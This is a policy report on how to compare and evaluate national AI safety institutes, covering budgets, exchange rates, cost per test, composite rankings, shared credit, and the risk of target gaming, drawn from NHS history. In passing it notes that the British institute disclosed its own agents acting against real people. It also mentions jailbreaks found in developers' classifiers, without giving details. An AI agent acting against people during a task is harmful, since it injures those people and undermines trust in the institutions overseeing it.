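| | Budget | Staff | Parent body | Power over developers | Main task | Published tests |
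|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | £60m (2026–27), before new money | Over 100 technical (July 2026) | Cabinet Office (since July 2026) | None | Testing, research | Some |
| US | $10m (fiscal 2026) | Under a third of the UK's (July 2026) | NIST, in the Commerce Department | None | Testing, standards | Stopped in June 2026 |
| EU AI Office | €46.5m to set up (2024) | ? | European Commission | Enforces the AI Act | Regulation | None by Sept 2024 |
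| Japan | ? | ? | Information technology agency (2024) | None (2024) | Testing methods, standards | None by Sept 2024 |
| Singapore | S$50m to set up (2022) | ? | University centre (2024) | None (2024) | Testing, safe design | One model red-teamed by Sept 2024 |
| South Korea | ? | ? | Electronics research institute (2024) | ? | ? | ? |
| Canada | C$50m over five years (2024–29) | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
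| France | ? | ? | Two public laboratories (2024) | None (2024) | Research on testing | None by Sept 2024 |
| India | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Australia | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |

A question mark marks a gap in the table, and the government may still have published the information. Most entries below the American row come from *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, which the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wrote in about September 2024. Reading down a column therefore means comparing Britain in 2026 with Japan in 2024. The annual reports and accounts of the host bodies are a good place to start filling the gaps, since a small institute may not publish its own.

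The column on legal powers is probably the most reliable of the old entries, because governments change laws less often than budgets. Only one of the six bodies that the think tank studied in detail, the EU AI Office, had regulatory powers in 2024.

### Three British figures

AISI has three published budget figures, which cover different periods. DSIT (2025) set out research budgets in October 2025 that gave AISI £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, or a further £240 million over those four years. AISI's website has continued to give its funding as £66 million per financial year, which was correct only until March 2026.

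The £240 million is part of the £2 billion in DSIT's settlement for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Adding the two figures would count AISI's money twice.

Under these plans, AISI's budget fell by 9 per cent in April 2026 and would then stay flat in cash terms. If prices rise by 2 per cent a year, £60 million in 2029–30 will buy what about £55 million bought in 2025–26. DSIT described the money as enough "to maintain current operations", but warned that all its figures might differ from actual spending.

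On 24 October 2026, the government announced another £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) calls this money "additional" but gives no period for it, although it says that £23 million for another body, the AI Economics Institute, will be spread over three years. AISI's future yearly budget depends heavily on how many years the £120 million covers.

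| If AISI gets the £120m over | Extra a year | Total a year |
|---|---|---|
| Four years, 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £30m | £90m |
| Three years, 2027–28 to 2029–30 | £40m | £100m |
| Two years, 2027–28 and 2028–29 | £60m | £120m |

In all three cases AISI gets £360 million over the four years from April 2026. The £120 million and the £66 million should not be added to give a yearly budget of £186 million. Until the Cabinet Office publishes a yearly split, an evaluator should use £60 million for 2026–27 and note that more funding is coming.

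The Cabinet Office also has to show that the original £240 million arrived. The money was in the settlement of DSIT, which the government has since abolished. According to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*, a minister told the House of Lords in July 2026 that AISI would join the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, and confirmed that UKRI would keep its £9.22 billion research budget. An evaluator should look for a similar assurance about AISI's budget, and then for the £240 million in the new department's accounts.

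### Making budgets comparable

The simplest mistake is to compare budget figures that cover different periods. The Centre for Future Generations listed Britain's £100 million beside America's $10 million, but the £100 million was an initial investment and the $10 million was one year's budget. Fiscal years also differ, running from October to September in America and from April to March in Britain. American fiscal 2026 overlaps half of Britain's 2025–26 and half of its 2026–27, so the matching British figure is £63 million, the average of £66 million for the first year and £60 million for the second.

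CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* gives an October 2026 exchange rate of £0.7472 to the dollar, which makes AISI's £63 million about $84 million. The American centre received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. AISI therefore had about 8.4 times as much.

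Journalists have reached different ratios. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts the British budget at about eight times the American one, which fits £60 million at that exchange rate. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. Dividing £60 million by $10 million without converting the currency gives six, which may explain the lower ratio.

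The gap could narrow if Congress passes a bill that would put the American centre into law and give it $20 million a year. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million. He proposed that amount in an amendment but withdrew it because nobody yet knew what the centre would need. Even $100 million (about £75 million) would be less than AISI's average yearly funding if AISI gets all its new money by 2030.

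**Purchasing power.** A pound may buy more of a researcher's time in London than its dollar equivalent does in Washington. If a researcher costs an institute $200,000 a year in America and £110,000 in Britain, including pension and overheads, then $10 million pays for 50 researchers and £60 million pays for 545. The British budget pays for 10.9 times as many researchers, though it is only 8 times as large at the market exchange rate. General purchasing power rates are based on what whole countries buy, so a rate based on researchers' pay would suit an institute better. Computing power has roughly the same price everywhere, so the market exchange rate is the right one for that part of the budget.

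**New money and relabelled money.** The EU AI Office's €46.5 million came from existing budgets, and Singapore built its institute out of a centre that had received its S$50 million two years before the international network existed. The extra £120 million for AISI, however, seems to be new. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) says the Budget provided new money for AI security but repackaged existing money for quantum technology. techUK had lobbied for the AISI increase, so it had some reason to present the increase as a victory.

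How much a new institute adds to a country's spending on AI safety depends on what the government spent on the same work the year before. If a government moves 40 people and their £8 million budget from a standards agency into a new institute and adds £2 million, the minister will announce a £10 million institute, but the country will be spending only £2 million more on AI safety. The staff may achieve more together than in scattered offices, but that benefit is different from extra money.

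**Staff employed and staff borrowed.** Michael Kratsios, the American government's top science official, wants CAISI to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", which suggests short stays. Borrowed staff can be excellent, but a headcount overstates how much working time they add. Suppose institute A employs 40 people full time. Institute B employs 25, borrows 30 academics for two days a week, and has lent 5 of its employees to a ministry. B could claim 55 people, but in full-time terms it has 25 + 12 − 5 = 32, fewer than A. Such loans matter in the American case because officials who move to the White House may stay on CAISI's payroll.

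Budgets also leave out in-kind support. AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing facilities, which is far more than its budget, though it will use only a small part of them. An institute that has to rent computing power could have a larger budget than AISI and still run fewer tests. Evaluators should list in-kind computing separately, in hours, because a facility's price doesn't indicate how much of it the institute used.

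### The £2.2 million test

A crude comparison of cost per test makes the American centre appear almost 12 times as efficient as AISI. AISI's £66 million divided by the 30 models it said it had tested is £2.2 million per model. The American centre's $10 million divided by its 40 evaluations is $250,000 (about £187,000) per evaluation.

Both calculations divide one year's money by more than one year's work. AISI tested the 30 models over about 25 months, up to December 2025. If it had spent £66 million a year over that period, the total would be £137.5 million, or about £4.6 million per model. This estimate is probably too high, because AISI was much smaller at the start.

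The calculation also counts all of an institute's spending as testing. AISI also paid for the persuasion study, the Inspect software, advice to ministers and more than £15 million in research grants. If testing took 40 per cent of the £137.5 million, the cost falls to about £1.8 million a model. This is close to the original £2.2 million, but only because two large errors nearly cancel out. Nobody outside AISI knows the true share, which could be 20 or 70 per cent.

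The American total is also a count of evaluations, not models. A fair comparison would need each institute's spending on testing, its number of tests and the staff-days they took, all from the same 12 months. Without the staff-days, the institute that ran the shallowest tests would probably rank first.

### Comparing institutes that do the same job

Cost per test makes no sense for an institute that mainly writes standards, so it's better to group institutes by task and compare them within each group. A useful starting point is the three core functions that Araujo and colleagues found in the British, American and Japanese institutes: research, standards and cooperation. Standards work ranged from light-touch procedures in Japan and the US to EU standards that feed into regulation. The table separates testing from research and adds regulation as a fourth group.

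| Task | Bodies that fit | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | UK, US, Singapore | Coverage rate, depth of access, fix rate |
| Writing standards | US, Japan, EU | Who adopted each standard and what they changed |
| Coordinating research | France, UK | How many laboratories use the shared tests and results |
| Regulating | EU AI Office | Breaches found and corrected, time taken |

Some bodies belong in two groups, and good results in one shouldn't offset poor results in the other. An evaluator can assign the institutes of South Korea, Canada, India and Australia to groups after reading their current mandates. The EU AI Office is the only regulator among the ten, so it's better to compare it with its own earlier years or with European regulators in other fields.

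Comparisons that ignore the groups can be unfair. The Centre for Future Generations compared how quickly institutes hired their scientific leaders. AISI had appointed research leads by the time it published its first progress report, after 81 days, and the American institute hired Paul Christiano as head of AI safety after 74 days. The EU AI Office had neither a chief scientist nor a head for its AI safety unit after more than 104 days. The think tank concluded that the office might be unsuited to a safety institute's work and should perhaps concentrate on regulation.

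That conclusion is reasonable, but the delay is weak evidence that the office was doing its own job badly. It had a law to enforce and a code of practice to draft, and it could start both without a chief scientist. The size of the delay also depends on the starting date. Counting from when each government announced and funded its institute, instead of when it named the leaders, puts the EU another 40 days behind the US and another 80 behind the UK.

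Comparisons within a group can be much more informative. Transformer looked at the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published about three of their 2026 models, GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable. The documents listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by the American centre. This comparison avoids most of the problems with budgets, because both institutes test models and the developers and period were the same.

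The comparison doesn't prove that AISI has better testers. AISI had about eight times the money and over three times the staff, so it could be expected to find more. The companies also chose which findings to list, and the American centre may have reported its own findings through classified channels. According to Transformer, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments in June. An evaluator can conclude that AISI had more visible effect on those models, but not that it would have done better with the same resources.

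The two institutes' governments also treat their advice differently. Transformer reports that the American centre seems to have tested Anthropic's models days before the June export restrictions, but that its results had little influence on the decision. Neither institute can force anyone to follow its advice, but Transformer judged that AISI had more influence across government, partly because it works with bodies such as the NCSC. An institute with excellent tests could therefore score badly on outcomes because of decisions its staff didn't make.

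### Why one ranking would mislead

A newspaper that still wanted to rank the institutes could use a composite index, which converts several indicators to a common scale, weights them and adds them up. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, published by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in 2008, is the standard guidance. It warns that a badly built index can mislead policymakers, and it recommends starting with a clear definition of what the index is supposed to measure.

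AI safety institutes have no common goal for an index to measure. The American centre, for example, is supposed to resist foreign regulation, while the EU AI Office enforces EU regulation.

The weights cause trouble even when the goal is clear. The table shows three invented institutes with scores out of 100.

| | Coverage | Standards | Public reporting | Equal weights | Half on coverage | Half on standards | Half on reporting |
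|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 50 | 50 | 57.5 | 42.5 | **50** |
| B | 30 | 90 | 30 | 50 | 45 | **60** | 45 |
| C | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 | **62.5** | 50 | 37.5 |

With equal weights, the three institutes tie. If one indicator gets half the weight and the other two a quarter each, a different institute comes first depending on which indicator gets half. The index maker's choice of weights therefore decides the ranking, and readers who see only the final order can't tell. The handbook recommends recalculating an index with other weights and methods and showing how much the ranks move, which in this case would show that the ranking is meaningless.

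Adding scores also lets a high score on one indicator offset a failure on another. C publishes nothing, yet it ties with A and B because it tests every model. Multiplying the three scores and taking the cube root instead gives A and B about 43 each and C zero. This method may be better if public reporting is essential, but it heavily penalizes an institute whose government forbids it to publish.

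Missing data would distort a real ranking even more, since the table of ten bodies has more than 25 question marks. Counting each gap as zero would put India and Australia last without any evidence about their work. Filling each gap with the average of the other institutes would reward secrecy. If the average for public reporting is 40, an institute that expects to score 10 gains 30 points by withholding the figure.

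An index might make sense for a single group, such as the institutes that test models, if they all supplied figures for the same year. But that group currently has about three members, few enough for a minister to compare in a table.

### Credit for joint work

Institutes sometimes work together, so adding their totals can count the same work twice. In 2024, for example, the British and American institutes jointly tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and each can fairly include these tests in its own total.

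Suppose three institutes each test 4 models alone in a year and test 5 others together. If each counts every test it took part in, each reports 9 and the sum is 27, although only 17 tests took place (12 alone and 5 together). Fractional counting gives each institute a third of a joint test, so each scores about 5.7 and the total is right. But it also penalizes cooperation, because if a fourth institute joined all 5 joint tests, the first three would each drop to 5.25, even if the newcomer made the tests better. Institutes should therefore publish the number of tests they led and the number they joined, and the network should publish the total without duplicates.

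Test counts don't show which institute found which flaws, and companies' accounts often don't either. When Anthropic described the jailbreaks that the British and American institutes had found in its classifiers, it generally credited both. If the two had first worked separately, an evaluator could divide the credit. Suppose the British institute would have found 12 flaws alone, the American institute 8, and the two together 15. If the British institute is counted first, it gets credit for 12 flaws and the American institute for the other 3. If the American institute is counted first, it gets 8 and the British institute 7. Averaging the two orders gives the British institute 9.5 flaws and the American institute 5.5, which add up to 15. Economists call each institute's average its Shapley value.

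This is a fair way to split a known total, but it depends on knowing what each institute would have found alone. It also ignores help that never appears in a list of flaws. For example, an institute that translates a joint test into Swahili might improve everyone else's results without finding any flaws itself. Each joint report could end with a short statement of who designed the test, ran it, paid for the computing and wrote the results, as many scientific journals require of their authors.

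Governments also share credit more loosely. In October 2026 the British government said that AISI was evaluating the latest models after work with the developers and the US government, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The government also said that two pilots had helped find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities in its systems, but it didn't credit AISI with this result. An evaluator should count a result for an institute only if a document names the institute and describes what it did.

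## Setting targets and combining the indicators

Once a government can calculate an institute's coverage rate or fix rate, ministers will be tempted to set a target for it, such as 80 per cent by next April. A target can make people work harder, but it can also make the rate less useful as evidence.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed, when writing about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People usually shorten this to the rule that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

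A fix rate is useful because developers that correct most of their faults are probably careful in other ways too. But if an institute's budget depends on its fix rate, its staff will look for ways to raise the rate without making developers more careful. The rate will then go up without any improvement in safety.

Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, describe how Soviet factory managers responded to targets. Planners based each year's target on the previous year's output, so a sensible director beat the plan by 5 per cent but never by 25, which is a ratchet effect. Under a threshold effect, producers who are already above the target let their performance slip down to it. Managers also neglected whatever the plan didn't measure, especially quality.

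### Targets in the English health service

From 2001 to 2005 the British government rated the trusts that run England's public hospitals and ambulances from zero to three stars. In the first year 12 hospitals got no stars, and six of their chief executives lost their jobs.

The most demanding target for ambulance trusts was to reach 75 per cent of calls that might be immediately life-threatening within eight minutes. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, found that 3 of 32 trusts met it in 2000–01, before the ratings covered ambulances, and 26 of 31 met it in 2004–05. Wales set the same target for the same year but published no ratings. Its ambulance service missed the 75 per cent target, then reduced targets of 65 and 60 per cent.

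Some of the English improvement was false. Inspectors expected the number of calls to fall gradually as response times lengthened, but in some trusts they found a spike at eight minutes and a gap just after it. Staff there had "corrected" the times of slightly late arrivals. About a third of trusts had made such corrections. The inspectors estimated that these added at most 6 per cent to a trust's performance, while reported performance had risen by up to 20 per cent, so much of the gain was probably real.

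Each ambulance trust decided which calls were life-threatening, and the share it put in that category ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50. A 2006 audit found that some trusts had changed a call's urgency afterwards to suit the response time. Performance also got worse on less urgent calls, which had a slower standard that counted for less in the ratings. The number of trusts meeting that standard fell from 18 in 2001–02 to 7 in 2004–05.

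The worst harm came from a target for first appointments at eye clinics in Bristol. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that the clinics met the target by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and that at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

Even so, Bevan and Hood thought nobody would want to go back to the service as it was before targets. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent by spring 2004. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) found that the four-hour target cut affected patients' time there by 21 minutes and reduced deaths by 14 per cent, although doctors also admitted more patients. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* argues that the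 shorter waits saved the lives, since deaths fell most where waits fell most and had no relationship with the extra admissions. Stoye works at the institute, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

Researchers disagree about the side effects of targets. Kelman and Friedman, in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, used data from all 155 English hospital trusts and found none of the expected distortions. But Bevan and Hood cite inspectors who found hospitals keeping patients in ambulances outside until staff could meet the four-hour target. Officially, 96 per cent of patients were seen within four hours in 2004–05, but only 77 per cent of surveyed patients said they had been.

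The evidence on planned operations is also mixed. *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) found that the targets reduced long waits compared with Scotland, which had no such regime. A later study of 2006 to 2009, quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Will a VA scandal happen in England* (2014), found that official waits fell sharply but total waits didn't, because patients were spending longer having tests before they joined the official list.

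The emergency targets probably worked as well as they did because speed is close to what emergency patients need. Even a crude push towards faster treatment can save lives. None of an institute's indicators is this close to its purpose, since testing a model protects nobody until someone acts on the result. So an institute should expect less benefit from targets than hospitals got, and at least as much distortion.

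### How an institute might distort its own figures

The table lists what might happen if ministers rewarded an institute for each figure in the first column.

| Target | Likely distortion | Figure to publish beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Many short tests of minor updates | Coverage rate and days spent per model |
| Access to models | Silence about developers that might withdraw it | Severe findings that reach the public |
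| Fix rate | Reports of trivial faults | Fix rate for severe faults |
| Recommendations accepted | Advice that officials already planned to follow | Recommendations that changed a draft policy |
| Technical staff | Quick hiring in whichever field is easiest | Retention, and people able to lead a test in each risk area |

Silence would be the hardest distortion to detect, because the institute's access grade and number of tests would both stay high. Only reviewers with security clearance would be likely to notice it.

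Deadlines and minimums would also cause threshold effects. If a test counts only after ten working days, many tests will end on the tenth day. If a fix has to pass a retest within 90 days, staff may downgrade a fault from severe to minor once they know the developer won't fix it. Some ambulance trusts downgraded urgent calls in the same way.

The inspectors caught the ambulance trusts because each had enough calls to make a spike obvious. An institute with 40 findings a year might have three or four suspicious ones, too few to distinguish from chance. An evaluator therefore has to read the records instead of relying on statistical checks.

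Many staff at an institute won't distort anything. Bevan and Hood describe a London hospital that twice reported its own poor transplant results and stopped operating. AISI similarly disclosed that its agents had acted against real people. But Bevan and Hood warn that honest organisations can learn to cheat if they keep losing out to those that do.

### A procedure for using the indicators

A government should choose four or five indicators that pass the tests for validity, denominator, timeliness, cost and resistance to manipulation. A small institute would find it hard to collect more than that honestly. The government should publish each indicator beside a second figure that would expose its most likely distortion, as in the table above. Bevan and Hamblin similarly supported recording how often ambulance crews restarted a patient's heart. If response times improved but that rate didn't,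 someone would have to explain how the trust had got faster.

The institute should give a range instead of a single number when a figure depends on how a term is defined or is based on only a few cases.

The indicators should not be combined into a single score, because a good overall score can hide a serious failure. The star ratings for English NHS trusts combined about 50 targets and indicators into one score, and Bevan and Hood point out that a trust with the top rating of three stars could contain a scandalously poor clinical service. One study they cite found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult critical care.

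There is a good argument for a single score, however. Bevan and Hamblin think managers respond to public rankings because they fear for their reputations. They cite an experiment with 24 hospitals in Wisconsin, in which those included in a public report made significantly greater efforts to improve than those that got the report privately or not at all. An institute without a score will face less of this pressure. But rankings work best with many similar organisations, and most countries have only one AI institute. A public ranking of developers, for example by their fix rates for severe faults, would work better, although a developer with a low rank might stop sharing its models.

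An outside evaluator with access to confidential records should check a random sample of cases. The institute should know that checks will happen but not which cases the evaluator will pick. Bevan and Hood compare this to speed cameras, where drivers may know the locations but not which cameras are switched on. The checks also have to continue after the first warning. Inspectors named the Wiltshire ambulance service as one of the worst offenders for altering response times, and its control room was still altering them up to three years later.

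The government should also fix the review date, perhaps every two years, so that ministers can't bring it forward after a bad headline or postpone it before an election. The figures should cover the whole period, because an institute could temporarily improve its results for a shorter one. According to surveys by the British Medical Association, hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the weeks when the government was measuring them. At each review, the evaluator should replace any indicator that people have learned to manipulate. DSIT had promised to enter all its evaluations in a government registry, which the Cabinet Office could use to record AISI's definitions and review date before any results come in.

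### A scorecard with conflicting results

The next table is a one-page scorecard for an invented institute.

| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested before release | 14 | 24 |
| Coverage rate, wide to narrow definition | 40–60% | 50–72% |
| Median working days with each model | 15 | 6 |
| Tests with safeguards switched off | 11 of 14 | 10 of 24 |
| All findings fixed within 90 days | 30 of 40 (75%) | 51 of 60 (85%) |
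| Severe findings fixed within 90 days | 7 of 10 (70%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Range for the severe rate, allowing for chance | 40–89% | 17–69% |
| Severe findings published | 5 | 2 |
| Technical staff | 80 | 100 |
| Staff who stayed the whole year | 85% | 78% |

The institute tested more models and covered a larger share of releases, whichever definition is used. But it had less than half as much time with each model and usually had to test with safeguards on. Its overall fix rate rose while the rate for severe faults fell. A minister who saw only the number of models tested, the overall fix rate and the headcount would think the institute had an excellent year.

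Two fair reviewers could disagree about this institute. One might recommend renewing its budget, since it hired 20 more people and covered more of a growing market, and developers decide how much time it gets. The fall in severe fixes could easily be luck. If developers were as willing to fix faults as before, chance would still produce a drop this large nearly one time in five. The fall in published findings is also weak evidence of a problem, because an institute can't publish a jailbreak that still works, and only four of this year's severe faults have been fixed.

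The other reviewer might recommend replacing the director. The institute found ten severe faults in 14 models last year and ten in 24 models this year, which suggests its tests have become shallower. All the growth in findings came from less serious faults, which developers fix more easily. On this reading, the institute took on more models than it could test properly, and developers learned they could ignore its most important reports.

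The evaluator could settle most of this within weeks by looking at four other kinds of evidence, whereas collecting the same scorecard for more years would settle it slowly, if at all.

| Evidence | Result that favours renewing the budget | Result that favours changing the director |
|---|---|---|
| Letters about access | The institute asked for 15 days and developers offered 6 | Developers offered 15 days and the institute used 6 |
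| Developers' replies on the six unfixed severe faults | The faults need long engineering work, which has begun | The reports were too vague to act on |
| All 20 severe faults from both years, rated again by outsiders who don't know the year | This year's faults are harder to fix | The two years' faults are about equally hard |
| A 15-day retest of six models chosen at random | Few new severe faults | Several severe faults that the institute missed |

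The results might support different conclusions. Suppose the letters show that developers cut access to six days, but the retest finds five severe faults that the institute missed. The institute didn't cause the shorter access, but it chose to test 24 models when it could have put more staff on 12. The evaluator should recommend fewer, deeper tests next year, and the government should raise the shorter access with the developers.

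### Expert review as an alternative

Instead of using numerical indicators, a government could ask a panel of experts to visit the institute every few years, read its files, interview staff and developers, and write a report. This is reasonable for bodies this young and small. To reliably detect a real fall from 70 to 40 per cent in the share of severe faults that get fixed, an evaluator would need about 40 severe faults in each year, and the invented institute had ten. The tests also change so quickly that an indicator may be out of date by the time it has a useful history.

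The health-service evidence partly supports expert visits too. Inspectors uncovered much of the gaming by visiting the trusts. Statistics alone might have missed a children's heart surgery unit in Bristol with very high death rates, but Bevan and Hood suggest that a visit might have exposed it because its staff were distressed by what was happening.

But a panel has weaknesses too. Most people who understand this work have ties to a developer or an institute, and in such a small field they may be reluctant to criticise colleagues they will meet again. A panel also can't tell whether access is better than it was three years ago unless somebody recorded what it was like then. And a polite private report may change nothing. Scotland used to publish data on hospital death rates in a form designed not to embarrass anyone, and Bevan and Hamblin report that hospital staff rarely used it.

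For now, the panel should make the judgement, using the indicators to decide what to ask. Bevan and Hood borrow a distinction between indicators that are "dials", which can be read directly, and "tin openers", which only show where to start looking. Nearly all of an institute's indicators are tin openers. In the invented case, the evaluator used the fall in severe fixes to identify six faults to ask about, and learned what had gone wrong from the developers' replies.

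Each panel member should write down a verdict before the group meets, and the final report should include any disagreement. The institute should start recording its figures immediately, even if nobody trusts them yet, because it can't reconstruct them later. If it reports 40 or more severe faults a year under stable definitions, the panel can give the fix rate more weight.
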